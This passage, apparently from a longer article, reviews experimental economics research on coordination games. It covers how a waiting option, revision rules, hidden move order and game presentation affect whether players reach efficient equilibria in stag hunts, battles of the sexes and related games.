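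Groups that succeeded usually kept succeeding. After rounds in which all four members followed the conditional plan, 99% of players chose it again in the next round. But if everyone waited and somebody then played safe, those who had followed the plan were about 43 percentage points less likely to choose it again.

### New partners every round

People who keep the same partners have a reason to take risks early, because success can benefit them in later rounds. Jin and colleagues therefore also ran sessions in which they reshuffled players within sets of eight for ten rounds.

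| | Simultaneous | With the option to wait |
|---|---|---|
| All four took the risk | 0.6% | 26.2% |
| All four played safe | 82.5% | 58.1% |
| Mixed choices | 16.9% | 15.6% |
| Average payoff | 42.6 | 43.7 |

The increase in efficient coordination is statistically significant, but the increase in payoffs is not. Mixed choices were about equally common in both versions, but they reduced payoffs much more when players had the option to wait. In the simultaneous game, 59% of the mixed groups had just one risk-taker and 7% had three. With the option to wait, 68% had three risk-takers. One person who waits and then plays safe can mislead everyone else in the group.

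A group that coordinates efficiently gains 10 points per player, or 40 in total, compared with everyone playing safe. When three players take the risk and the fourth doesn't, the three lose 40 each, or 120 in total. A group therefore needs three successes to make up for one failure of this kind.

In the published counts, players with the option took the risk in 231 of 640 choices, and the whole group did so in 168 of those cases, or 73%. The risk is worth taking only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time, so players who trusted the signal earned about 41 on average, less than the 45 they could have had for certain. They relied on forward induction slightly too much, whereas Rows in the battle of the sexes with a 300 option relied on it too little.

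### Who waits and then plays safe?

After the sessions with changing partners, each participant decided whether another participant would receive 15 points or 5. They got 15 themselves either way. They then guessed what someone else would choose. Jin and colleagues compared the answers with the plans that 160 participants had followed in the games with a waiting option:

| Gave the other person 15 | Expected others to do so | People | Safe at once | Wait, then safe | Conditional |
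|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 144 | 23% | 7% | 68% |
| Yes | No | 6 | 72% | 23% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 2 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| No | No | 8 | 17% | 59% | 23% |

The theory assumes that players are like the 144 people in the first row, who make up 90% of the participants. The other rows mostly fit the theory too. People in the second row avoid pointless harm but don't trust others to do the same, so they have good reason to play safe at once, and they usually did. But these groups are tiny, and participants answered the questions only after playing. Jin and colleagues found no sign that bad experiences in the game had affected the answers.

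Spite can't explain all of the misleading behavior. The first row contains so many people that it accounts for about six in ten of the choices to wait and then play safe. These participants had declined to take points from a stranger when they had nothing to gain, yet they risked doing so in the game. Some may not have realized that waiting could hurt anyone. In an unpaid questionnaire, most people who reported using this plan gave answers that suggested spite, but others were confused, and a few were retaliating against a partner who had done it to them.

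### Did the message sound like a promise?

In the first sessions, the message told players who had waited that nobody had chosen the safe action in the first period. Some players might have read this as a promise that nobody would choose it later. To check this, Jin and colleagues let players wait, commit to the safe action or provisionally choose the risky one. The new message said that nobody had chosen the safe action and that everyone had either waited or chosen the risky one.

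With fixed partners, the estimated rate of efficient coordination was 11 percentage points lower than in the main waiting version, not a statistically significant difference. It was still 35 points higher than in the simultaneous game. Only ten groups played this version, so the wording could have had a moderate effect that the test did not detect. But the wording probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because all the sessions with changing partners also used a revised message.

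### Which action has to be final?

Waiting can signal an intention to take the risk because a player who wants the safe payoff could already have locked it in. Jin and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing which first-period choices were final. Eleven groups played the simultaneous game, and 12 played each of the other versions. All groups had fixed partners and saw how many people had made each choice.

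| Final in the first period | Efficient coordination compared with simultaneous play | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous game | – | 42.2 |
| Safe action only | +43 points | 48.7 |
| Neither action | +24 points (not significant) | 46.4 |
| Risky action only | +10 points (not significant) | 42.6 |

When neither action is final, the first period is cheap talk, so neither subgame perfection nor iterated weak dominance rules out the bad outcome. Average payoffs still rose significantly. When everyone announced the risky action, players followed through about as often as those who had waited in the version where the safe action was final. But groups reached this point less often, because players were more willing to choose the safe action when they could take it back. The evidence that a final safe action works better than talk is only suggestive, because the 19-point difference in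 efficient coordination between the two versions is not statistically significant and the difference in payoffs is significant only at the 10% level.

When only the risky action is final, a player can take it early to encourage the others to follow. In theory, this works with two players, for the same reason that a visible first move does. With four players, someone who sees one or two others commit may still doubt the rest. The most common plan in the experiment was to wait and take the risk only if all three others had already done so. If everyone follows that plan, nobody goes first and all four play safe.

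Other theoretical work also suggests that waiting can be harmful when it means postponing the productive action. In Chamley and Zhou's *Delay and Learning in Coordination* (2022), people with private information can delay an investment that pays off only if enough others invest. When delay costs little, they can coordinate less than if everyone had to decide at once. *The effect of options on coordination* reaches a similar conclusion about the option to delay one's own action, although giving people longer to wait for others to act does help. In both papers, a person who waits has not yet contributed, whereas in the Shanghai game, a person who waits has passed up a chance to back out.

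Players can also use waiting to hide selfish plans in games where one player has to give way. Shtudiner and co-authors (2013) studied the kind of entry game used by Kaplan and colleagues and found that a waiting option improved coordination and profits overall but made the least cooperative pairs worse off. Players in those pairs used the wait to disguise that they intended to enter.

### Commitment instead of inference

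Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested a different way to improve coordination in a minimum-effort game. Before the game, players announced efforts and could revise them at random times, so they gradually became committed to their announcements. In theory, this leaves only the efficient outcome. In the laboratory, it significantly raised payoffs and led to more efficient play than several kinds of non-binding communication.

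The idea comes from *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020). In a revision game, players start with prepared actions, watch each other, and get random chances to change them until a deadline, when the prepared actions take effect. Suppose both players in the 4, 3, 0 game have prepared the safe action, and Row gets a chance to revise and switches to the risky one. Row can't switch back without another chance, so Column can follow with much less risk. Even if Row will never get another chance, switching is worthwhile as long as Column is more than 75% likely to get one before the deadline and will use it to follow. The threshold is the same as in the simultaneous game, but Row's confidence can now come from the revision rules, which both players know.

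Column only needs to see what Row has prepared and know that Row may be unable to change it, and doesn't have to work out why Row switched. The mechanism that Avoyan and Ramos tested therefore relies on commitment and on reasoning backward from a deadline, while the one in the Shanghai game relies on forward induction. Players who waited in the Shanghai game had not committed to the risky action, so the others had to infer that those players would take it.

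Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues show that when two players in a revision game prefer different equilibria, play almost always leads to just one of them. Which one depends on the payoffs and on how often each player gets a chance to revise.

Players may also be able to coordinate efficiently without taking turns. In *Coordinating by Not Committing*, Dutta and Ishii (2014) let players rule out some of their own future actions over several periods before the game begins. The players always move simultaneously, but the only equilibrium outcome of the stag hunt is the efficient one.

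*On the Equivalence of Synchronous Coordination Game and Asynchronous Coordination Design* (Pan, 2024) studies groups that can commit only to the efficient action, as in the least successful Shanghai treatment. It compares games in which everyone can commit in each period with games in which players move in a planned order, and judges each by its worst plausible equilibrium. With the same number of periods, the best planned order guarantees exactly as much as letting everyone commit in each period.

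The Shanghai groups may have done so badly when only the risky action was final because they had too few periods. They had one chance to commit before the final choice, which is enough to guarantee efficiency for two players but not for four. With three chances, backward induction would guarantee it for four. After one player commits, the other three still have two chances before the final choice. After another commits, the remaining two have one, which puts them in the same position as a two-player group. The first player can therefore commit safely.

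In Kuhle's model of noisily observed preparations, the efficient outcome doesn't depend on commitment. The hunt starts only when both players agree, so a patient player can keep preparing for the risky action and wait to agree until the partner seems to have prepared for it too. If a player could force the hunt to start without giving up any payoff, players would lose this protection and the safe equilibrium would become possible again.

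## Does the order of moves matter when nobody can see the earlier move?

Waiting and revising can help players coordinate because they learn something about each other before the final choice. An experimenter can remove that information and keep only the order by telling Column that Row has moved first, but not what Row chose. In a battle of the sexes, this procedure raised the share of pairs that matched from about 46% to about 65%. The effect has usually been weaker in other games, and some researchers have found none.

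### Why a hidden order should make no difference

One move can come before another because it happens earlier or because the other player knows its outcome when choosing. Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, calls these priority in time and priority in information. A player who knows a move's outcome must be choosing after it, but a player can also choose later without knowing the outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognized the difference but built their theory on information alone.

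In their view, a hidden first move leaves the battle of the sexes with the same payoff table and the same three equilibria as simultaneous play. But players may still reach different equilibria in the two versions. When a game has several equilibria, players may settle on one because of a detail that doesn't affect payoffs, and the order of moves could be one such detail. A timing effect in the battle of the sexes would therefore show that timing matters, but the players could still be in equilibrium. A timing effect in a game with only one equilibrium would be harder to explain.

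In 1990 the economist David Kreps asked whether anyone could find two game trees that have the same payoff table but that people play differently, and if so, whether the differences would follow some principle.

### The battle of the sexes with a hidden first move

In their 1993 experiment, Cooper and colleagues ran the battle of the sexes without an outside option, once with simultaneous moves and once with a hidden first move. Camerer reports how often Row and Column players chose X, Row's favorite. The last three lines of the table follow from those figures if the two players chose independently.

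| | Simultaneous | Row first, move hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rows choosing X | 62% | 88% |
| Columns choosing X | 35% | 70% |
| Pairs meeting at X | 22% | 62% |
| Pairs meeting at Y | 25% | 4% |
| Pairs missing each other | 54% | 35% |

The hidden order helped pairs match, but only Rows gained from it. At these rates, the average Row would earn about 377 instead of 180, and the average Column about 145 instead of 192. Giving way was still the better choice for Columns. With 88% of Rows playing X, a Column could expect 176 from giving way and 72 from holding out for Y. In the simultaneous game, holding out had been better, with an expected payoff of 228 compared with 124 for giving way.

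Row gave up nothing by moving first, so Column had no sacrifice to interpret, and forward induction can't explain the change. The share of Columns who gave way was 35% in simultaneous play and 92% after Row had turned down 300. When Row only moved first, unseen by Column, the share rose about 60% of the way from 35% to 92%. A player with an outside option also acts first, so some of what looks like forward induction in those games may be an effect of order.

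### Acting as if the move were visible

Camerer suggests that when players know somebody has already moved, they think harder about what that person wanted. Column works out that Row probably chose X and gives way. Row expects this, and so can safely choose X. Knowing that a move has happened would then be much like having seen it. Camerer, Marc Knez and Roberto Weber called this virtual observability.

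They later turned the idea into a rule for choosing among equilibria, in Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and “Weak Link” Coordination Games*. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, break the rule into five steps:

1. Take a game in which later players can't see earlier moves.
2. Keep the order of moves, but imagine that everyone can see them.
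3. Find the subgame-perfect equilibria of this imagined game.
4. If one of them is also a Nash equilibrium of the real game, expect players to reach it.
5. If none of them is, expect the order to make no difference.

When the second player can see the first move, backward induction leads both players to choose X in the battle of the sexes and the risky action in the 4, 3, 0 stag hunt. Both outcomes are also equilibria when the first move is hidden, so the rule selects them. If players followed the rule, telling them who moves first would be enough to get both to choose the risky action in the stag hunt.

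The rule builds on manipulated Nash equilibrium, an older idea that Amershi, Sadanand and Sadanand developed in working papers from 1985 onward. They too assumed that players behave as if they could see earlier moves. They presented this as a kind of forward induction, because later players infer what earlier players must have done. But those inferences are based on the order of moves and the first mover's interests. With an outside option or burned money, the second player can also reason from what the first player visibly gave up.

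The reasoning behind virtual observability is circular. Row chooses X because Row expects Column to guess X, and Column guesses X because Column thinks Row expects that. The same reasoning is equally consistent for Y, and the payoffs don't favor either choice. Both players therefore have to use the order of moves to decide whether to start from X or Y.

The order of moves could matter without anyone imagining that a hidden move is visible. People may accept that whoever goes first should get their way, as they might in a queue. X is then a focal point, and Column can give way without thinking about what Row did or why. Huck and Müller's first movers had an advantage even when they could "burn" only zero, which also suggests that a first move can matter without revealing anything. In the battle of the sexes, virtual observability and the first-mover focal point lead to the same prediction,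 so Cooper and colleagues' result can't distinguish between them.

### A game in which nobody has a different favorite

Weber and colleagues chose the minimum-effort game because the two explanations make different predictions about it. Everyone in that game wants effort 7, so there is no conflict for a rule that the first mover gets their favorite to settle. They therefore expected no timing effect if this rule was the whole explanation. Virtual observability predicts an effect, because backward induction would lead everyone to 7 if each player could see the earlier choices, and everyone choosing 7 is also an equilibrium when the choices are hidden.

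The separation isn't perfect. Naming a first mover might lead the others to consider that this person wants effort 7, which could make 7 stand out more. But everyone in a simultaneous group already knows that all the others want 7, so it isn't obvious what considering the first mover's wish would add.

In an experiment by Weber and colleagues, groups of three chose either simultaneously or one after another without seeing earlier choices. Li (2007) reports in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?* that average effort, on a scale from 1 to 7, was about one level higher when players moved in sequence. Weber and colleagues describe the effect as real but not substantial. In the working paper version, Weber, Camerer and Knez (1996) interpreted the weak effects as favoring virtual observability over the idea that people use the first mover's advantage to pick an equilibrium.

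They also varied the order in the ultimatum game. The responder stated the smallest acceptable offer without seeing the proposer's offer, so either player could go first. Capra and colleagues report that the order affected responders slightly, but that proposers made nearly identical offers in all versions. Weber and colleagues suspected that timing mattered little because players felt strongly about fairness.

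### Was it the order or the history?

Li pointed out a problem with the effort experiment. Groups stayed together, the same person always moved first, and everyone saw the results after each round, so the others knew the first mover's previous choice even though they couldn't see the current one. A first mover could choose high effort in round one, accept a loss, and so persuade the others to follow in later rounds.

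Li first repeated the experiment over ten rounds with students in Shanghai, using the payoffs from Van Huyck and colleagues' minimum-effort game. With fixed groups, the hidden order again raised effort by about one level. Li then tested the hidden order with nine students who changed groups every round. Average effort began at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2 in the last three rounds. The lowest effort in a group was above 1 in only two of 30 cases.

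This comparison is too weak to support Li's conclusion that the timing effect vanishes completely when partners change. Li reports no simultaneous minimum-effort game with changing partners, so we can't tell whether effort would have fallen further if players had moved simultaneously. Also, nine people who keep meeting each other in one session count as only one independent observation.

Repeated play alone can't explain the original gap either, because people in the simultaneous groups could also use their early choices to encourage each other. In another of Li's treatments, the members of a fixed group chose at the same time but were permanently labelled as first, second and last mover. Effort rose by as much as it had in Weber and colleagues' experiment. The labels may have led the group to watch one person's past choices, and led that person to expect this. If so, the order mattered because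 it created a leader whose record everyone could see.

A better test of Li's argument is a two-player stag hunt with changing partners, which Li ran with both kinds of timing. If both players took the risk, each earned 0.9 yuan, and if both played safe, each earned 0.3. If only one took the risk, that player got nothing and the other got 0.6. The risk was worth taking only if a player was more than 50% confident that the partner would take it too.

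| Session | Number of choices | Risky choices |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden order, first session | 80 | 9% |
| Hidden order, second session | 120 | 29% |
| Simultaneous, first session | 100 | 41% |
| Simultaneous, second session | 120 | 8% |

Overall, players took the risk 21% of the time when they moved in a hidden order and 23% of the time when they moved simultaneously. Virtual observability predicts that the hidden order should lead players to take the risk in the stag hunt, but these results show no sign that it did. The two sessions with simultaneous moves differed from each other by 33 percentage points, though, so four sessions could have revealed only a very large effect.

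Li's objection doesn't apply to Cooper and colleagues' battle of the sexes, because participants changed partners. So among experiments with changing partners, the clearest effect of a hidden order of moves comes from a game in which the players prefer different equilibria. This fits the first-mover focal point explanation better than virtual observability, which should work at least as well when the players prefer the same equilibrium.

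### Three or more players

Rapoport thought that the point of announcing an order might be too obvious with only two players, and that any effect might be limited to games with several equilibria. So he ran three experiments with larger groups, two of them in games that aren't mainly about matching.

The one closest to the battle of the sexes had 36 students at Baylor University, who formed new groups of three in every round. Each player chose a, b or c, and nobody earned anything unless all three chose the same letter:

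| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose a | $10 | $6 | $2 |
| All choose b | $2 | $10 | $6 |
| All choose c | $6 | $2 | $10 |

In 20 of the rounds, players knew the order of moves but couldn't see earlier choices. They picked the first mover's favorite 63% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they ignored the order. Players in the last position did so almost as often as those in the first (59% and 66%), although it wasn't their own favorite. Rapoport didn't report the results of the simultaneous rounds, so the comparison is with chance, not with how people played in those rounds.

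Even so, if the three players chose independently at these rates, only about a quarter of groups would have met at the first mover's favorite. Students also differed widely. Of the 36, 14 chose the first mover's favorite in at least 17 of the 20 rounds, while others seemed to ignore the order or always chose the same letter. The average rate rose only from 61% in the first ten of these rounds to 64% in the last ten, so experience changed the effect little.

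In another experiment, 70 students in Haifa played a game in groups of seven. Each could keep 6 shekels or contribute them, and everyone received 12 if at least four people contributed. If the moves were visible, the first three players could keep their money, and the last four would all have to contribute for the group to receive the 12. With hidden moves, players in the first three positions contributed 19% of the time and those in the last three 39%. The order influenced people in the predicted direction, but at these rates a group would average only about two of the four contributors it needed.

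Each student played this game from both an early and a late position, so Rapoport could see who responded to the order. In 28% of the paired choices, students switched from keeping to contributing, as the theory of visible moves predicts. In about 6% they switched in the opposite direction, and in the other two thirds they made the same choice in both positions.

In the third experiment, five players each asked for an amount from a shared pool of money, and if the requests added up to more than the pool contained, nobody got anything. The players never learned the others' requests or the results, so they had no history to rely on. On average, the first player asked for 139 points and the last for 102. In an earlier experiment in which players could see the previous requests, the averages were 172 and 102, so the order of moves had roughly half the effect when requests were hidden.

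Rapoport also asked players to estimate what the others had requested. The earlier players were in the sequence, the more they expected those before them to have requested. Their estimates for the players after them didn't depend on position. People seem to have thought about what had already happened and much less about how later players would respond. This is a problem for virtual observability, which requires the first mover to anticipate the second mover's reasoning.

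Rapoport considered two explanations for these results. The order of moves might be a cue that people use to coordinate, learned from everyday situations in which going first is an advantage. Or the information set, which theorists use to record what a player knows, might leave out something that people use. Rapoport found the first explanation less convincing for the shared pool, because that game has only one equilibrium in which everyone asks for the same amount.

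But the shared pool also has unequal equilibria, which the order of moves could help select. If everyone knows that the pool holds 500 points, any set of requests that adds up to exactly 500 is an equilibrium. In that version, though, the position effect was small and not statistically significant. The first player requested 95 points and the last requested 85. Perhaps the order mattered little because 100 each was such an obvious division. The effect was clearest when players were unsure how large the pool was, and neither of Rapoport's interpretations explains why.

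### Trees and tables

The way an experimenter presents a game can suggest an order of moves even when there isn't one. A payoff table treats the players alike, but a game tree has to show one player's move at the top and the other's below it, even if the game is simultaneous. A line then joins the nodes that the second player can't tell apart. A participant who looks at such a tree may well conclude that the player at the top goes first.

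Muller and Sadanand (2003), in *Order of Play, Forward Induction, and Presentation Effects in Two-Person Games*, varied both the order of moves and the presentation of the games. Their 120 participants played a total of 1,800 one-shot games. The moves were simultaneous, sequential but hidden, or sequential and visible, and participants saw each game as either a tree or a table. The games were a battle of the sexes, the same game with an outside option, and a game with three strategies in which virtual observability and the elimination of dominated strategies lead to different predictions.

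When participants knew the order of moves but could not see the earlier move, their choices shifted away from those made in simultaneous play and toward those made when the earlier move was visible. This shift was clearest in the simpler games when the game was shown as a table, and it faded as the games became more complex. The presentation also had a strong effect. Participants who saw the game as a tree seemed to think in sequence even when the moves were simultaneous, which may be why announcing an order changed their choices less.

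These findings help explain why Huck and Müller's option to burn money gave first movers an advantage in a tree but not in a table. They also make it harder to compare experiments. If one laboratory shows its simultaneous game as a tree and another uses a table, the first laboratory's benchmark may already include a timing effect, so it may find little improvement when it announces an order. Andrew Schotter and two colleagues had earlier found large differences between trees and tables in some games, but they changed the description and the apparent order at the same time.

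The question also matters for theory, because Kohlberg and Mertens thought that a good theory should give the same solution to any two games whose payoff tables differ at most in duplicate strategies. The five-round argument about burning money depends on this principle. If people play the tree and the table differently, no single solution derived from the table can describe both. Capra and colleagues note that several newer models of behavior drop Kohlberg and Mertens's requirement.

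### What an order might bring to mind

Psychologists have suggested that timing changes what kind of situation people think they are in. Abele, Bless and Ehrhart proposed in 2004 that simultaneous moves remind people of games of chance, where they have no control over what happens. A sequence reminds them of dealing with other people, whose actions depend on each other, even if they can't see those actions. Abele and Ehrhart added in 2005 that acting at the same time can make people feel more like a group, so simultaneous moves should produce more cooperation in some games. Capra and colleagues report that experiments with stag hunts and public goods games support both ideas.

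The two ideas can imply opposite effects. In a stag hunt, moving in sequence might make players more aware that they depend on each other but less inclined to feel like a team. Without knowing how strong each effect is, it is hard to predict whether moving in sequence, with earlier moves hidden, should help a new group coordinate.

Camerer describes another effect of timing in matching pennies, where one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they choose different sides. Players who wanted to mismatch were more willing to pick heads or tails themselves if they went first, and more often left the choice to a random device if the other player had already chosen. People seem reluctant to bet on a guess about something that has already happened. In a stag hunt, this reluctance could make the second mover more cautious, the opposite of what virtual observability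 predicts.

Timing effects may also disappear as people gain experience. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) studied bargaining in Copenhagen. Players A and B each demanded part of 100 points and got nothing if their demands added up to more than 100. B could choose whether to see A's demand before responding. A can demand 99 and leave B with 1 if A knows that B will look, but an equal split is the natural result if A knows that B won't. Refusing to look therefore helps B only if A knows about it.

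In two of the versions, A didn't know whether B had chosen to look at A's demand. B made this choice either before or after A made the demand, and the timing should make no difference. If B chose first and treated the hidden decision as if A could see it, B would refuse to look. Over 15 rounds, B players refused 18% of the time when they decided first and 11% when they decided second. Poulsen and Roos found weak evidence of a timing effect in the early rounds and none that lasted. When A could see the decision, the share of B players who refused rose from less than 40% to more than 85%, so the players were evidently able to learn when a commitment was useful.

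This was a bargaining game, so its results may not carry over to a stag hunt or battle of the sexes. B players who looked also saw that a hidden refusal would have gained them nothing. In a battle of the sexes, the effect of a hidden order can last because experience does much less to correct it. Once most Rows choose X, Columns learn to choose X too.

### Games with only one equilibrium

If the order of moves only helps players choose among equilibria, it should have no effect in a game with only one equilibrium. Güth, Huck and Rapoport (1998) found no effect in such games when players could solve them by eliminating dominated strategies. Penczynski (2016) did find an effect in a hide-and-seek game whose only equilibrium requires players to randomize. According to Capra and colleagues, players in that game reasoned more steps ahead when they moved in sequence, without seeing the earlier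 move, than when they moved simultaneously.

Capra and colleagues tested the question directly with 108 participants in California. They also defined a broader version of virtual observability, which drops the requirement that the outcome be an equilibrium of the real game. In this version, the first mover mistakenly believes that the second mover can see the move and will respond to it. The second mover knows the move is hidden but correctly predicts what the first mover will do.

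One of their games was the Traveler's Dilemma. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travelers, and each claims between $4 and $8, in steps of 50 cents. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the traveler who made it gets $1 more and the other gets $1 less. If the claims are equal, both get that amount. Each traveler wants to claim slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $4.

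The original rule predicts that a hidden order will have no effect here, while the broader version predicts a large one. A first mover who thinks the claim is visible expects the second mover to undercut it by 50 cents, whatever it is. Claiming $8 then earns the first mover $6.50, because the second mover claims $7.50 and the first mover pays the $1 penalty. Claiming $4 earns only $4. The broader version therefore predicts that first movers will claim $8 and second movers $7.50.

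First movers claimed less on average than second movers, $5.57 compared with $6.14. The same people claimed an average of $5.94 in the simultaneous game. The equilibrium claim of $4 was chosen by 37% of first movers, 15% of second movers and 26% of players in the simultaneous game. Timing therefore affected claims in a game with one equilibrium, but in the opposite direction from the one the broader theory predicts.

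The difference between first and second movers is fairly well supported, but it is less clear that people behaved differently when they went first than when they played simultaneously. Of the first movers, 33% claimed less than they had in the simultaneous game and 19% claimed more. Capra and colleagues report that the average change was significant at the 5% level, but they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction. The theory they were testing predicted a change in the other direction, so a two-tailed test would have been more appropriate, and the result would not have been significant at the 5% level on that test. Each participant also played each version only once.

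In the other game, an investor with $4 decided how much to pass to a trustee, and the experimenters tripled that amount. The trustee decided how much to send back without seeing what had arrived. If the trustee sent back less than twice the amount passed, the transfer failed and both were left with $2. In the only equilibrium, neither sends anything. The broader theory predicts that an investor who goes first will pass all $4, expecting the trustee to infer this and return enough. If the trustee goes first, it predicts that neither will send anything.

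The order of moves made almost no difference. Investors passed an average of $1.94 when they went first and $1.98 when they went second. Trustees sent back $5.52 when the investor went first and $5.37 when the trustee did. Capra and colleagues suggest that concerns about fairness and trust outweighed any effect of timing, as Weber and colleagues had suggested for the ultimatum game.

These results count against the psychological explanation for the original rule, that first movers act as though others can see their hidden moves. If they did, they should also claim more in the Traveler's Dilemma. Capra and colleagues think moving first may instead make people examine the game more closely, which would also fit the hide-and-seek result. The results don't refute the rule itself in coordination games, where it was meant to help players choose among several equilibria.

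But thinking more carefully can't by itself lead Row to choose X in a battle of the sexes, because Y is an equally sensible choice if Column is going to choose Y. Row also needs a reason to expect Column to choose X. A shared belief that the first mover should get their favorite provides one, without requiring anyone to treat a hidden move as visible. It also explains why the effect is strongest where players want different equilibria, and why a hidden order has had so little effect on strangers playing a stag hunt.
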